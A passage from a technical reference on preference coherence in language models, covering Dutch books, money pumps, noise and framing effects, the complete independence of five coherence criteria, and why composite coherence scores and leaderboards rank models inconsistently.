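| Most likely answer to each question | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, but a model that always gives its most likely answer takes the first two numbers from view 1 and the third from views 2 and 3. If each bet pays $100, the model would buy a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40.

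Goldstein concludes that every next-word predictor is exploitable in this way across separate prompts. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the model remains uncertain about which probability to state. If the model had been trained to state the weighted average, its most likely answers would be 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Goldstein also accepts that a model may avoid the problem within a single conversation, as GPT-OSS largely did when it was given all 14 questions together.

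### Prices that don't match

Dutch books involve uncertain events, but an agent can make a similar mistake with ordinary goods. Suppose it values item x at $100 and item y at $80, but would pay $35 to swap y for x. A trader can take advantage of this in three steps:

| Trade | The agent pays | The agent receives | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader sells it y | $80 | y | −$80 |
| It swaps y for x | y and $35 | x | −$115 |
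| The trader buys x back | x | $100 | −$15 |

The agent ranks x above y in both its prices and its swaps, so its ranking has no cycle. The trader profits from the gap between the $35 swap amount and the $20 difference between the agent's prices for x and y. The trader could also profit if the swap amount were below $20. For example, if the agent required only $5 to swap x for y, the trader could sell it x for $100, give it y and $5 for x, and buy y back for $80, again making $15.

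The agent must be willing to sell x for the most it would have paid to get x. If it would not sell x for less than $115, the trader makes no profit. These amounts must also stay the same as the agent spends its money.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that six models gave mismatched prices. They gave each model a short description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, such as a low fare above all else. Some questions asked for the most that this person would pay for one item. Others listed prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The researchers asked each model 300 questions, collected 15 answers to each, and compared the averages.

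Their price test compares a model's answer about a pair with the difference between its answers about the two items, after allowing for the listed prices. The agent above would fail it by $15. Their path test compares the answer about a pair with the sum of the two answers that link the pair through a third offer. For example, if moving from z to y is worth $20 and moving from y to x is worth $20, moving directly from z to x should be worth $40.

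In the table, a model fails a comparison if the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy excludes zero. The last three columns show the typical error that remains after fitting the best possible dollar value to every item, as a percentage of the average listed price.

| Model | Path test failed (of 96) | Price test failed (of 48) | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 41 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
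| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 37 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 40 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 31 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 42 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 20 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

Together, the six models failed the price test in 211 of 288 comparisons, but the two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 19. There may be more reversals among the comparisons where one answer was close to zero, but the models were evidently much more consistent about which offer was better than about how much better it was.

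Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, the discrepancy was at least a quarter of the average listed price in 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons, against nine of the 216 comparisons for flights and apartments. The hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night. The typical errors in the table are harder to compare, because the hotel fit had only three adjustable values for 23 questions, while the other fits had about one for every two questions.

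Qwen had few failures partly because its answers were noisy. Its typical error on apartments was $65, compared with $38 for Claude, but its answers varied so much that the error could have been due to chance, while Claude's smaller error could not.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers divided four changes, such as a longer flight, into more and more steps. Depending on the model, the sum differed from the direct answer by 0.5% to 8.3% of the listed price with two steps, and by 10.5% to 36.2% with 16 steps.

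Ford and colleagues point out that consistent dollar amounts guarantee a transitive ranking, but not the reverse. If moving from z to y is worth $20 to an agent, from y to x $20, and from z to x $55, its ranking is transitive, with x best and z worst. Yet a trader could charge the agent $55 to go directly from z to x, then pay it $20 for each step back to z through y, and keep $15.

The study involved no trading, and the models judged what someone else would pay. It also assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. This assumption excludes people who would pay less for an upgrade once they had spent most of their budget. Under it, an AI shopping assistant that used one kind of question to buy and the other to make swaps could lose its user's money.

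### The cost of noise

With only two options, a cycle is impossible. An agent that picks the concert (A) over the play (B) with probability 0.55 can nevertheless lose money if it draws a fresh answer for each offer. A trader keeps offering whichever ticket it doesn't hold, for a small fee. The agent accepts 45% of the time when it holds A and 55% of the time when it holds B. After any offer it holds A with probability 0.55, so in the long run it accepts

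0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495

of all offers, or about 49.5 out of 100. At $1 a swap, it pays about $50 for tickets that it keeps giving back.

Unlike a Dutch book, this scheme doesn't guarantee a loss after any fixed number of offers. The agent could refuse every offer, although the probability of refusing 100 in a row is negligible. Over 100 offers, it would make between 40 and 59 swaps in 95% of cases, and it might finish with either ticket. A trader who can stop at any time only has to wait until the agent holds its original ticket again. This round trip takes about four offers on average and costs the agent two fees.

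In general, the agent accepts a share 2p(1 − p) of the offers, where p = p(A,B). This is also the probability that two fresh answers to the same question disagree, so the cost measures a lack of repeatability. An agent with p = 0.99 would make only about two swaps in 100 offers.

The calculation assumes that the fee is too small to affect the answers. If the fee halved the odds of accepting, the agent would still make about 33 swaps. If the fee had no effect but the agent took a majority vote of 101 answers before each decision, it would still make about 26. The agent would do better to draw one answer and keep to it.

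A single noisy ranking, the model that Chawla and colleagues tested, may describe this agent's preferences well, but it doesn't protect the agent's money.

In an experiment reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), a large majority of participants gave different answers to the same question, even when they knew it would be repeated several times in a row. This doesn't show that a trader could exploit them, because a person who varies their answers on purpose could still refuse to pay for each change.

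### Switching the frame

The trader can exploit the agent whose ranking reverses between print and speech. This agent prefers A to B in print and B to A in speech, and it starts with A. The trader reads out an offer to swap A for B for a $1 fee, and the agent accepts. The trader then prints an offer to swap B for A for another $1, and the agent accepts again. The agent now has A again and $2 less, and the trader can repeat this for as long as the agent has money.

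The loss is certain only if the trader controls the frame. If every offer is in print, the agent keeps A and pays nothing. If a coin toss chooses the frame each time, the agent accepts half of the offers on average, as a noisy agent with p = 0.5 would.

An agent that knew its ranking would reverse could refuse to pay for any swap. It could also use memory, refusing only to take back goods it had held when it had more money. It would then pay $1 for B and stop.

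Real models' choices are both noisy and affected by framing. In Buchanan and Foster's fit, Ministral 3 8B had a 64% chance of choosing the safer of two portfolios when they were described in sentences, and a 61% chance of choosing the riskier one when they were shown in a table. If a small fee didn't affect these probabilities, a trader who used only one format would get the model to accept 46 to 48 of every 100 swaps offered, while a trader who offered the safer portfolio in sentences and the riskier one in tables would get it to accept about 62.

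### Are these preferences really transitive?

A defender of coherence can reply that all four agents violate some wider requirement of consistency, even though a narrow test finds no cycle. This is true, but the requirement is different in each case:

| Agent | Requirement it violates | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on both rain and no rain | Additive probabilities | Certain |
| Has mismatched prices | One dollar value for each item | Certain |
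| Draws a new answer for each offer | Repeatability | Expected, and grows with the number of offers |
| Has opposite rankings in two frames | Invariance | Certain if the trader controls the frame |

For the first two agents, the reply can be extended by showing that their preferences contain a cycle. Suppose the trader improves each offer to the agent with mismatched prices by a dollar, so that the agent strictly prefers to accept. It buys y for $79, pays $34 to swap it for x, and sells x for $101. The agent prefers each resulting position to the one before: y and $79 less than it started with, then x and $113 less, then neither good and $12 less. But it also prefers its starting position to being $12 poorer, so its ranking of goods and money together has a cycle, even though its ranking of x and y does not.

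The rain agent's purchases form a similar cycle if we treat each one as a preference for everything the agent holds after the trade over everything it held before. Two bets that together always pay $1 are worth exactly $1, but the agent pays $1.20 for them. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* connects this to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's view that such an agent's choices also depend on how the options are framed.

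These hidden cycles have a general explanation. Suppose an agent has fixed, transitive preferences over its total holdings, prefers more money to less, and accepts an offer only if it prefers what it would then hold. If only trades change its holdings, then by transitivity it must prefer its final holdings to its initial ones, so it can't end up with the same goods and less money.

This argument doesn't apply to the noisy agent, because that agent doesn't act on one fixed preference, or to the agent with two rankings, because its preference changes with the frame. Andrews would count inconsistencies that arise only from paraphrasing as violations of the axioms under test. That makes sense for training a model to be consistent in every frame, but it doesn't separate failures of invariance from failures of transitivity.

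The argument also requires that nothing happens between trades. Suppose an agent prefers the concert to the play, but prefers a coin toss between the play and a football match to a coin toss between the concert and the match. It holds the lottery between the concert and the match, and pays $1 to replace the concert with the play. If it then wins the play, it pays another $1 to swap it for the concert. Either way, it ends up with the ticket it would have had without trading, but has lost $1 if that ticket is for the match and $2 if it is for the concert.

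This agent's preferences violate the Independence Axiom, but they can still be complete and transitive over every lottery and sum of money, the same in every frame, and perfectly repeatable. In this version of the money pump, the agent looks only one step ahead, and it would refuse the first swap if it foresaw the second. Gustafsson argues that other money pumps work against agents who violate Independence even when they know the trader's whole plan.

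## Which combinations of the five criteria are possible

Some agents with cyclic preferences avoid exploitation, and some with transitive preferences are exploited, so neither transitivity nor freedom from exploitation implies the other. For each of the five criteria, some agent fails it but meets the other four, so no criterion follows from the rest.

### Five agents with one failure each

These agents, like the others in this section, are illustrations made for this reference. They choose among a concert ticket (A), a play ticket (B) and a football ticket (C). One of them also considers getting back a lost wedding album (D), an example from *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) of a good that is hard to compare with others.

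| Agent | Transitive | Complete | Invariant | Stable | Safe from exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A; refuses every swap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks the tickets A, B, C but can't compare D with any of them; refuses every swap | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks the tickets A, B, C in print and C, B, A aloud; refuses every swap | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
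| Ranks the tickets A, B, C in January and C, B, A from February; refuses every swap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranks the tickets A, B, C; accepts every swap that carries a fee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the agent with the cycle fails transitivity. The agent that considers the album has no preference involving D, so D cannot be part of any chain of preferences. The two agents that reverse their rankings each follow a single order at any one time in any one frame. Transitivity has to be judged within one time and frame here, because answers pooled across frames or months could contain cycles.

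Completeness fails only for the three pairs of tickets that contain D. Every agent, including the one with the cycle, has a preference between the tickets in every other pair.

The agent that changes its ranking in February passes the invariance test, because in any given month it gives the same answers in print and aloud. The agent that reverses its ranking between print and speech is stable, because both rankings stay the same from month to month. The agent with the album is stable if it is allowed to answer "can't compare", because it gives that answer every time. If it had to choose and tossed a coin, its answers would not be repeatable.

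The four agents that refuse every swap can't lose money by trading. The last agent pays $1 to swap A for B and another $1 to swap back. It is the least natural of the five because it pays for a ticket it ranks lower. The agent in the previous section that violates the Independence Axiom is a more natural example because it prefers every swap it accepts, but its trades involve lotteries.

### Complete independence

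Two failures together might force or prevent a third, so the table doesn't settle whether failures can occur in every combination. A logical example from Bandeira, Cerioli and Viana's *Notions of Independence* can be put in terms of the weather. The three statements are "it is raining", "it is windy", and "it is cold, and either raining or windy". Any one can be false while the other two are true, but if the first two are both false, the third must be false too.

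E. H. Moore's *Introduction to a Form of General Analysis* (1910) defined a stronger form of independence. A set of requirements is completely independent if every pattern of passes and failures is possible. Five requirements have 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so proving that they are completely independent requires an example of each.

Sheffer's original five postulates for the algebra of true and false were independent but not completely so. One required at least two elements, and any system with fewer automatically satisfied three of the others because it was too small to violate them. In *Sheffer's Set of Five Postulates for Boolean Algebras*, Taylor (1920) raised the minimum to four elements and gave 32 small systems, one for every pattern of satisfied and violated postulates.

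Finding each example separately soon becomes laborious. *A Set of Completely Independent Postulates for the Linear Order η* (Gaba, 1920) has seven postulates and so needs 128 examples, which Gaba built by combining eight definitions of "less than" with 16 sets of points. Two of the postulates closely resemble completeness and transitivity: of any two different points, one is less than the other, and if p is less than q and q is less than r, then p is less than r.

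One of Gaba's definitions violates both transitivity and completeness. Under this definition, one point is less than another only if the first lies less than a third to the left of the second. Then 0 is less than 0.3 and 0.3 is less than 0.6, but neither 0 nor 0.6 is less than the other.

### Building all 32 patterns

Gaba's method also works for agents. Each criterion gets one part with two settings:

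| Criterion | Setting that passes | Setting that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Prefers A to B, B to C and A to C | Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Completeness | Considers only the three tickets | Also considers D, which it can't compare with any ticket |
| Invariance | Has the same preferences in print and aloud | Reverses every preference when the options are read aloud |
| Stability | Has the same preferences in January and February | Reverses every preference in February |
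| Freedom from exploitation | Refuses every swap | Accepts every swap that carries a fee |

Any choice of settings gives a possible agent, and no setting affects the result on another criterion. Reversing a ranking produces another ranking, reversing a cycle produces a cycle in the other direction, and reversal leaves a gap unchanged. The two trading rules do not depend on the agent's preferences, so they work with any preferences. The five criteria are therefore completely independent.

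All 32 agents give repeatable answers within a given frame and month. Counting repeatability as a sixth criterion would double the number of patterns to 64. Each agent would have a noisy version that gives the opposite answer about two tickets one time in ten, which leaves the majority relation unchanged.

A test of stability has to keep the frame fixed. Suppose an agent reverses its ranking between January and February, and also reverses it when it hears the options instead of reading them. An experimenter who used print in January and speech in February would get identical answers, because the two reversals cancel out, and might conclude that the agent was both invariant and stable.

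Criteria can be completely independent and still overlap. If an agent's preferences are transitive when the options are printed, and are the same in every frame, they must also be transitive when the options are read aloud, so the experimenter doesn't need to repeat the test for cycles. Bandeira and colleagues discuss a similar overlap in mathematics, where two of three completely independent axioms together imply part of the third.

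### The price of refusing every swap

Half of the 32 agents avoid losses only because they refuse every swap. If such an agent ranks the tickets A, B, C from best to worst and holds C, it would turn down A even if A were free. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* has a stricter standard, called opportunism, under which an agent must neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain. An agent that refuses a free improvement fails it.

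The other half will pay for tickets they like less. The 32 patterns therefore show which combinations the definitions allow, but we can learn little from them about agents whose trades depend on their preferences.

### One trading rule, 16 patterns

Suppose instead that every agent uses the same trading rule. A trader offers to exchange one item for another, either free or for a small fee. The agent accepts unless it ranks the result, fee included, below what it holds now. It looks only one step ahead and ignores past trades. The trader chooses the frame and date of each offer and the item the agent starts with.

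The fee is too small to outweigh a strict preference, and paying it doesn't change the agent's preferences. It is enough to break a tie, so an agent that is indifferent between two items swaps them only for free. An agent with a preferential gap between two items can't compare them, and the fee doesn't change that, so the agent will pay to swap them in either direction.

Under this rule, failing any of the other four criteria leads to a loss:

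| Failure | Starts with | Accepts | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | A | C for $1, then B for $1, then A for $1 | A and $3 less |
| Can't compare A with D | A | D for $1, then A for $1 | A and $2 less |
| Prefers A to B in print and B to A aloud | A | B for $1 aloud, then A for $1 in print | A and $2 less |
| Prefers A to B in January and B to A from February | B | A for $1 in January, then B for $1 in February | B and $2 less |

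Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences, as with the drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar. The drinker starts with the unsweetened cup, accepts 999 free swaps, each for a cup with one more grain, and then pays to swap the sweetest cup for the unsweetened one. Hara and colleagues note that an agent without strict cycles is safe from a strict money pump. The drinker still loses money because the trading rule also allows free swaps between equally ranked items.

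The loss from a gap depends most on the trading rule. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to accept every step. The pump against the gap isn't forcing, because the agent has no preference for either swap and could protect itself by swapping only for strict improvements. Petersen proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that when outcomes are certain, even an agent that looks one step ahead can't be forced into a sure loss unless its preferences contain a cycle in which at least one link is a strict preference and the others are strict preferences or indifference.

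The gap between A and D must also remain when either option comes with a fee. If the gap remained when D came with a dollar less, but the agent preferred D when A came with a dollar less, the agent would pay to get D and then refuse to pay to return to A. Gustafsson assumes this doesn't happen, on the grounds that a difficulty in comparing two things should be symmetrical.

An agent whose preferences change with the frame can lose money even if it is merely indifferent in one of the frames. Suppose it prefers A to B when it reads the options and ranks them equally when it hears them. It will swap A for B at no charge after hearing them, then pay to get A back after reading them.

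A change in preferences over time is less useful to the trader than the other three failures, which allow the trader to repeat the trades indefinitely. If the agent's preferences change only once, the trader can profit only once, and not at all if the agent already holds its January favourite. Such a change is also less clearly irrational. Gustafsson holds preferences constant in every money pump and sees nothing irrational in revising them. Someone who buys a football ticket and later pays to exchange it may just have changed their mind.

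An agent whose preferences are transitive, complete, invariant and stable can't be exploited. It has the same ranking in every frame and every month. Each swap it pays for moves it up that ranking, and no free swap moves it down, so it can't pay and still end up with its original item.

The other four criteria therefore determine whether the agent is exploitable, so only 2⁴ = 16 patterns are possible. In 15 of them the agent fails at least one of the four and can be exploited, and in the other it passes all five. This holds only for simple swaps, not for the bets, lotteries and mismatched prices in the previous section.

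### Inferring one criterion from another

The assumptions behind each inference are as follows:

| Inference | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A cycle leads to a loss | The agent pays for what it prefers, looks one step ahead and ignores past trades |
| A gap leads to a loss | The agent pays for swaps it can't rank, ignores past trades, and has a gap that survives a fee in either direction |
| A change between frames leads to a loss | The agent acts on its preference in the current frame, and the trader chooses the frame |
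| A change over time leads to a loss | The agent acts on its current preference, starts with a suitable item, and trades both before and after the change |
| Meeting the other four criteria prevents a loss | The offers are simple swaps, and the agent never accepts one that it ranks lower |
| The absence of a loss shows that the agent meets the other four | The agent follows the common trading rule, and the trader has tried every relevant sequence of offers, frame and date |

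An agent with cyclic or incomplete preferences can use foresight or memory to avoid a loss, as earlier money pumps showed. An argument for one criterion can also assume another. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, though his argument against cycles doesn't. *There are no coherence theorems* uses this dependence to argue that if the case for completeness fails, the case for transitivity is in doubt too.

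Thornley also argues there that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may be false. The result about 16 patterns can be proved only because the trading rule contains such assumptions. To find out whether a particular person or program follows the rule, an experimenter has to observe its trades.

Suppose an experimenter offers a shopping program 100 swaps, all in the same wording on the same afternoon, and the program loses nothing. If it refused every swap, the experimenter learns nothing about its preferences. If there is good evidence that the program follows the common rule, and the offers included every sequence that could have exposed a cycle or a gap in its preferences, the experimenter can rule out both for those items and that wording. The program might still reverse its preferences in another format or a month later.

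A loss is harder to interpret because 15 of the 16 patterns allow one. The experimenter can narrow down the cause by repeating the offers in one frame and one short session. If the program still loses money under the common rule, its preferences within that frame must be intransitive or incomplete. The experimenter can then find out which by asking about each pair directly, with and without a small bonus.

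## Why composite coherence scores rank the same models in opposite orders

A composite coherence score combines a model's results on several criteria into one number, usually a weighted average. Since a model can do well on one criterion and badly on another, the choice of weights often decides which of two models ranks higher.

### When no weighting can reverse the order

Suppose model X scores x<sub>k</sub> on criterion k, model Y scores y<sub>k</sub>, and the criterion has weight w<sub>k</sub>. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. X's composite score then exceeds Y's by

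w<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>2</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub> − y<sub>n</sub>)

If X scores at least as well as Y on every criterion, no term in the weighted difference between X's score and Y's is negative, so Y can't come out ahead. If Y is better on even one criterion, giving that criterion nearly all the weight puts Y ahead. X therefore keeps its lead under any weights only if it dominates Y, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

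Buchanan and Foster's table of 12 models has six indices, but every model scores 1.000 on two of them. Including those two in an average raises all the scores and leaves the order unchanged. The other four are completeness (answering with a listed label), reflexivity (treating two identical portfolios alike), transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The 12 models form 66 pairs, and one model dominates the other in only 10 of them:

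| Model | Models it dominates |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B, Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| GPT-4o Mini | Qwen 3 14B, Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
| Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 4 31B |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemma 4 31B |

These counts and the composites below are calculations from the published table. Buchanan and Foster don't combine their indices.

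Agreement on ten pairs is little more than chance would produce. If four criteria ranked the models independently and without ties, all four would order a given pair the same way with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 1/8, or about 8 pairs in 66.

Some of the other 56 pairs are reversible only in principle. GPT-4o Mini matches or beats GPT-4o on three indices and trails it on reflexivity by 0.001, a gap that sampling noise could easily produce. If only reflexivity and IIA counted, GPT-4o would lead only if reflexivity got more than 99.6% of the weight. Still, every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku can come first under some weighting. Ten of the 12 are first or joint first on at least one index, and Gemma 2 9B leads if completeness and reflexivity each get half the weight.

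### GPT-4o against Llama 3.1 8B

| | Completeness | Transitivity | Average of these two | Reflexivity | IIA | Average of these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.878 |

On the first average, GPT-4o ranks second of the 12 models and Llama ranks tenth. On the second average, Llama ranks first and GPT-4o ranks eleventh. Across all 12 models, the two averages have a rank correlation of −0.28.

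GPT-4o leads by 0.051 on the first pair of indices and trails by 0.723 on the second. It therefore has the higher composite only if the first pair gets more than 93% of the weight. The threshold is high because most models score close to 1 on completeness and transitivity, so their scores on those indices differ little.

A common remedy is to rescale each index so that the lowest of the 12 models scores 0 and the highest scores 1. GPT-4o then needs just over 80% of the weight on the first pair to rank above Llama. But a rescaled score depends on which other models are in the table. The lowest transitivity score is Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.857, the figure that conflicts with Buchanan and Foster's text. Removing Haiku lowers GPT-4o's threshold to 77%, although the original scores for GPT-4o and Llama are unchanged.

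Removing Haiku changes other models' ranks much more. With the four rescaled indices weighted equally, Qwen 3 8B ranks sixth of 12, ahead of Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without Haiku, it ranks tenth of 11, behind both. Its transitivity of 0.957 is then the lowest in the table, so its rescaled score on that index drops from 0.70 to 0.

How a single index is built can matter as much as the weights. Llama's high reflexivity score is partly due to its weak response to money. Changing the weights can't correct for that, because they are applied only after the index has been calculated.

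### Two scores from the same answers

In Ajayi and colleagues' ladder experiment, two measures calculated from the same answers ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. The researchers wrote 146 seven-step ladders of improving outcomes and had GPT-5.5 audit them. They kept a ladder if GPT-5.5 chose the better step in at least 95% of 42 direct comparisons, put all seven shuffled steps in the intended order, and did not find strong evidence that the steps also changed something else. One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The last check was lenient, since only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it and the researchers also counted 115 inconclusive results as passes.

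The 100 ladders had 30 comparison statements each, which gave 3,000 curves per configuration. Each curve shows how often, out of 20 answers, a model chose the ladder's option as that option improved. There were 16 configurations, nine without reasoning and seven with it. One of the nine was a base model, which had no training for chat.

Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall. The second measure is the share of curves with a statistically significant rise under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test for an ordered trend.

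| Configuration | Never falls | Rank of 16 | Significant rise | Rank of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 1 | 58.0% | 16 |
| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 79.5% | 2 | 79.1% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 76.0% | 3 | 63.5% | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, no reasoning | 71.9% | 6 | 89.6% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 15 | 86.1% | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 16 | 87.4% | 2 |
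| Average of all 16 | 59.5% | | 77.2% | |

The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the full table, is about −0.58. A composite that averaged them would rank Nemotron first and drop Opus with reasoning from first place to tenth.

Four possible curves show how the measures come apart:

| Share of answers choosing the ladder's option, from worst step to best | Never falls | Significant rise |
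|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | Fail | Fail |

A flat curve never falls, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because it never rises. Coherent preferences can produce a flat curve. For example, a model that values saving a life above any sum of money will reject every step of a money ladder. The second curve fails strict monotonicity because of one answer out of 20.

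Many of Opus's curves are flat. Its average response barely changes from the worst step to the best, with or without reasoning. Yet Opus with reasoning chose the better step in 98.2% of direct comparisons between two steps of the same ladder, so it can distinguish better steps from worse ones. Since 80.1% of its curves never fall and only 58.0% rise significantly, at least 22.1% never fall but show no significant rise.

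The base model has the opposite profile: at least 77.3% of its curves rise significantly but dip somewhere. The researchers scored it from its probabilities instead of sampled answers, which may reveal small dips that 20 answers would hide. Their appendix offers another explanation, a strong trend in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% of its curves that passed the trend test, which counts only rises.

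Ajayi and colleagues use the trend test to check that the models respond to the ladders at all, not to rank them by coherence, since low monotonicity would mean little if the steps had no effect on the answers. Averaging the two measures would therefore penalise a model whose firm preferences no step on the ladder overturns. A third measure, how well a ladder's steps help predict answers the researchers had set aside, correlates much more strongly with strict monotonicity (0.81).

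The study's conclusion about reasoning also depends on the measure. The study tested six models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of them and lowered it in GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. It lowered the share of significant rises in all six.

Even strict monotonicity is a composite, because it averages over topics. Of the 100 ladders, 29 are about US politics and one is about religion. With reasoning, models passed on 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Weighting the 12 topics equally would make the single religion ladder count for about 8% of the score instead of 1%.

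### Counting one property twice

If two measures respond to the same property, an average gives that property double weight. Decisiveness is an example, because an agent that follows one ranking with probability p on every pair gives cyclic answers to a triple with probability p(1 − p). Suppose one agent has p = 0.99 and another has p = 0.80, and that the firmer agent's preferences change more often with the frame:

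| | Firm agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Triples without a cycle | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Pairs with the same majority preference in two frames | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average of confidence and frames | 0.745 | 0.80 |
| Average of all three | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Adding the cycle measure puts the firm agent ahead, even though anyone who knows p can calculate that measure without another experiment.

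The same thing happens on public leaderboards. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face built from six tests of 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, but each counts in full. To estimate how many separate things a set of tests measures, the researchers split the variation in scores into uncorrelated components and calculated

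effective dimensions = 1 / (λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

where λ<sub>i</sub> is component i's share of the variation. Six equal components would give 6, and a single component would give 1. The leaderboard's six tests gave 1.7.

Removing MMLU-Pro hardly changes this number, but it drops the leading model to fourth place and moves 1,477 models by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first. When they kept the weights close to equal, the leader still changed in 12%. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st in mathematics.

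One remedy is to make similar tests share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) bases the weights on a chosen measure of how different the tests are. In the two-agent example, confidence and the cycle measure would each get about a quarter of the weight and the frame measure about half. The noisy agent would then lead again, by 0.81 to 0.745.

Sharing weight exactly among similar tests can make the weights change abruptly. Suppose three tests closely resemble one another and a fourth differs from them, so the three share half the weight. If the three are equally alike, each should get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the same logic gives those two 1/8 each and the third 1/4. The three can be as similar as we like in both cases, so a negligible difference would change a weight from 1/6 to 1/4. Berriaud and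 Wattenhofer therefore require only that near-duplicates have similar weights and that adding one hardly affects the weights of tests unlike it.

Correlation between scores should not be the only measure of how much two coherence criteria differ, because scores on logically independent criteria can still rise together across every model tested so far. A composite that treated such criteria as duplicates would give each less weight, making it less sensitive to the first model that passes one and fails the other.

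### Leaving a criterion out

Omitting a criterion gives it a weight of zero, and this choice is easy to miss because people make it before they discuss weights. There is a good case for omitting Buchanan and Foster's completeness index, because it measures only whether a model answers in the required format.

Without it, the number of pairs in which one model dominates the other rises from 10 to 28. The two Llama 3.1 models, which have the lowest completeness scores in the table, are now the only ones that no other model dominates. Llama 3.1 70B dominates GPT-4o, which ranked second on the average of completeness and transitivity. This doesn't show that the Llamas are the most coherent models, because the reflexivity and IIA indices both reward noisy answers.

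Sha and Zhao also ranked the models using every set of four tests from the leaderboard's six. Depending on the set, the Kendall correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. (Kendall's measure is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders.) They conclude that the choice of tests matters more than the weights. Their figures don't quite establish this, because they measured the effect of weights by changes in the top-ranked model and the effect of omitting tests by changes across the whole ranking.

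### Averages and minimums

A weighted average lets a strength make up for a weakness. For indices of national wellbeing, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe a family of averages in which one number, p, controls how far this goes:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((x<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + x<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

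This p is unrelated to the choice probability. At p = 1, the composite score is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. A country that scores 0.5 on two indicators and one that scores 1 and 0 have the same average, but their lowest scores are 0.5 and 0.

Switching from the equal-weight average of the four indices to their minimum also reverses the order of some models in Buchanan and Foster's table. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku on the average, 0.697 to 0.599, but lower on the minimum, 0.000 to 0.072. Reflexivity is the lowest score for 11 of the 12 models, so the minimum ranks nearly all of them on that index alone.

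Which rule is better depends on how failures cause harm. The minimum is better if a trader can choose the offers and how they are presented, because one serious failure may be enough to lose the model money, whatever its other scores. If a model is used for many kinds of question and each failure does a little harm, an average describes the total harm better, provided the weights reflect how often each failure occurs and how much harm it does.

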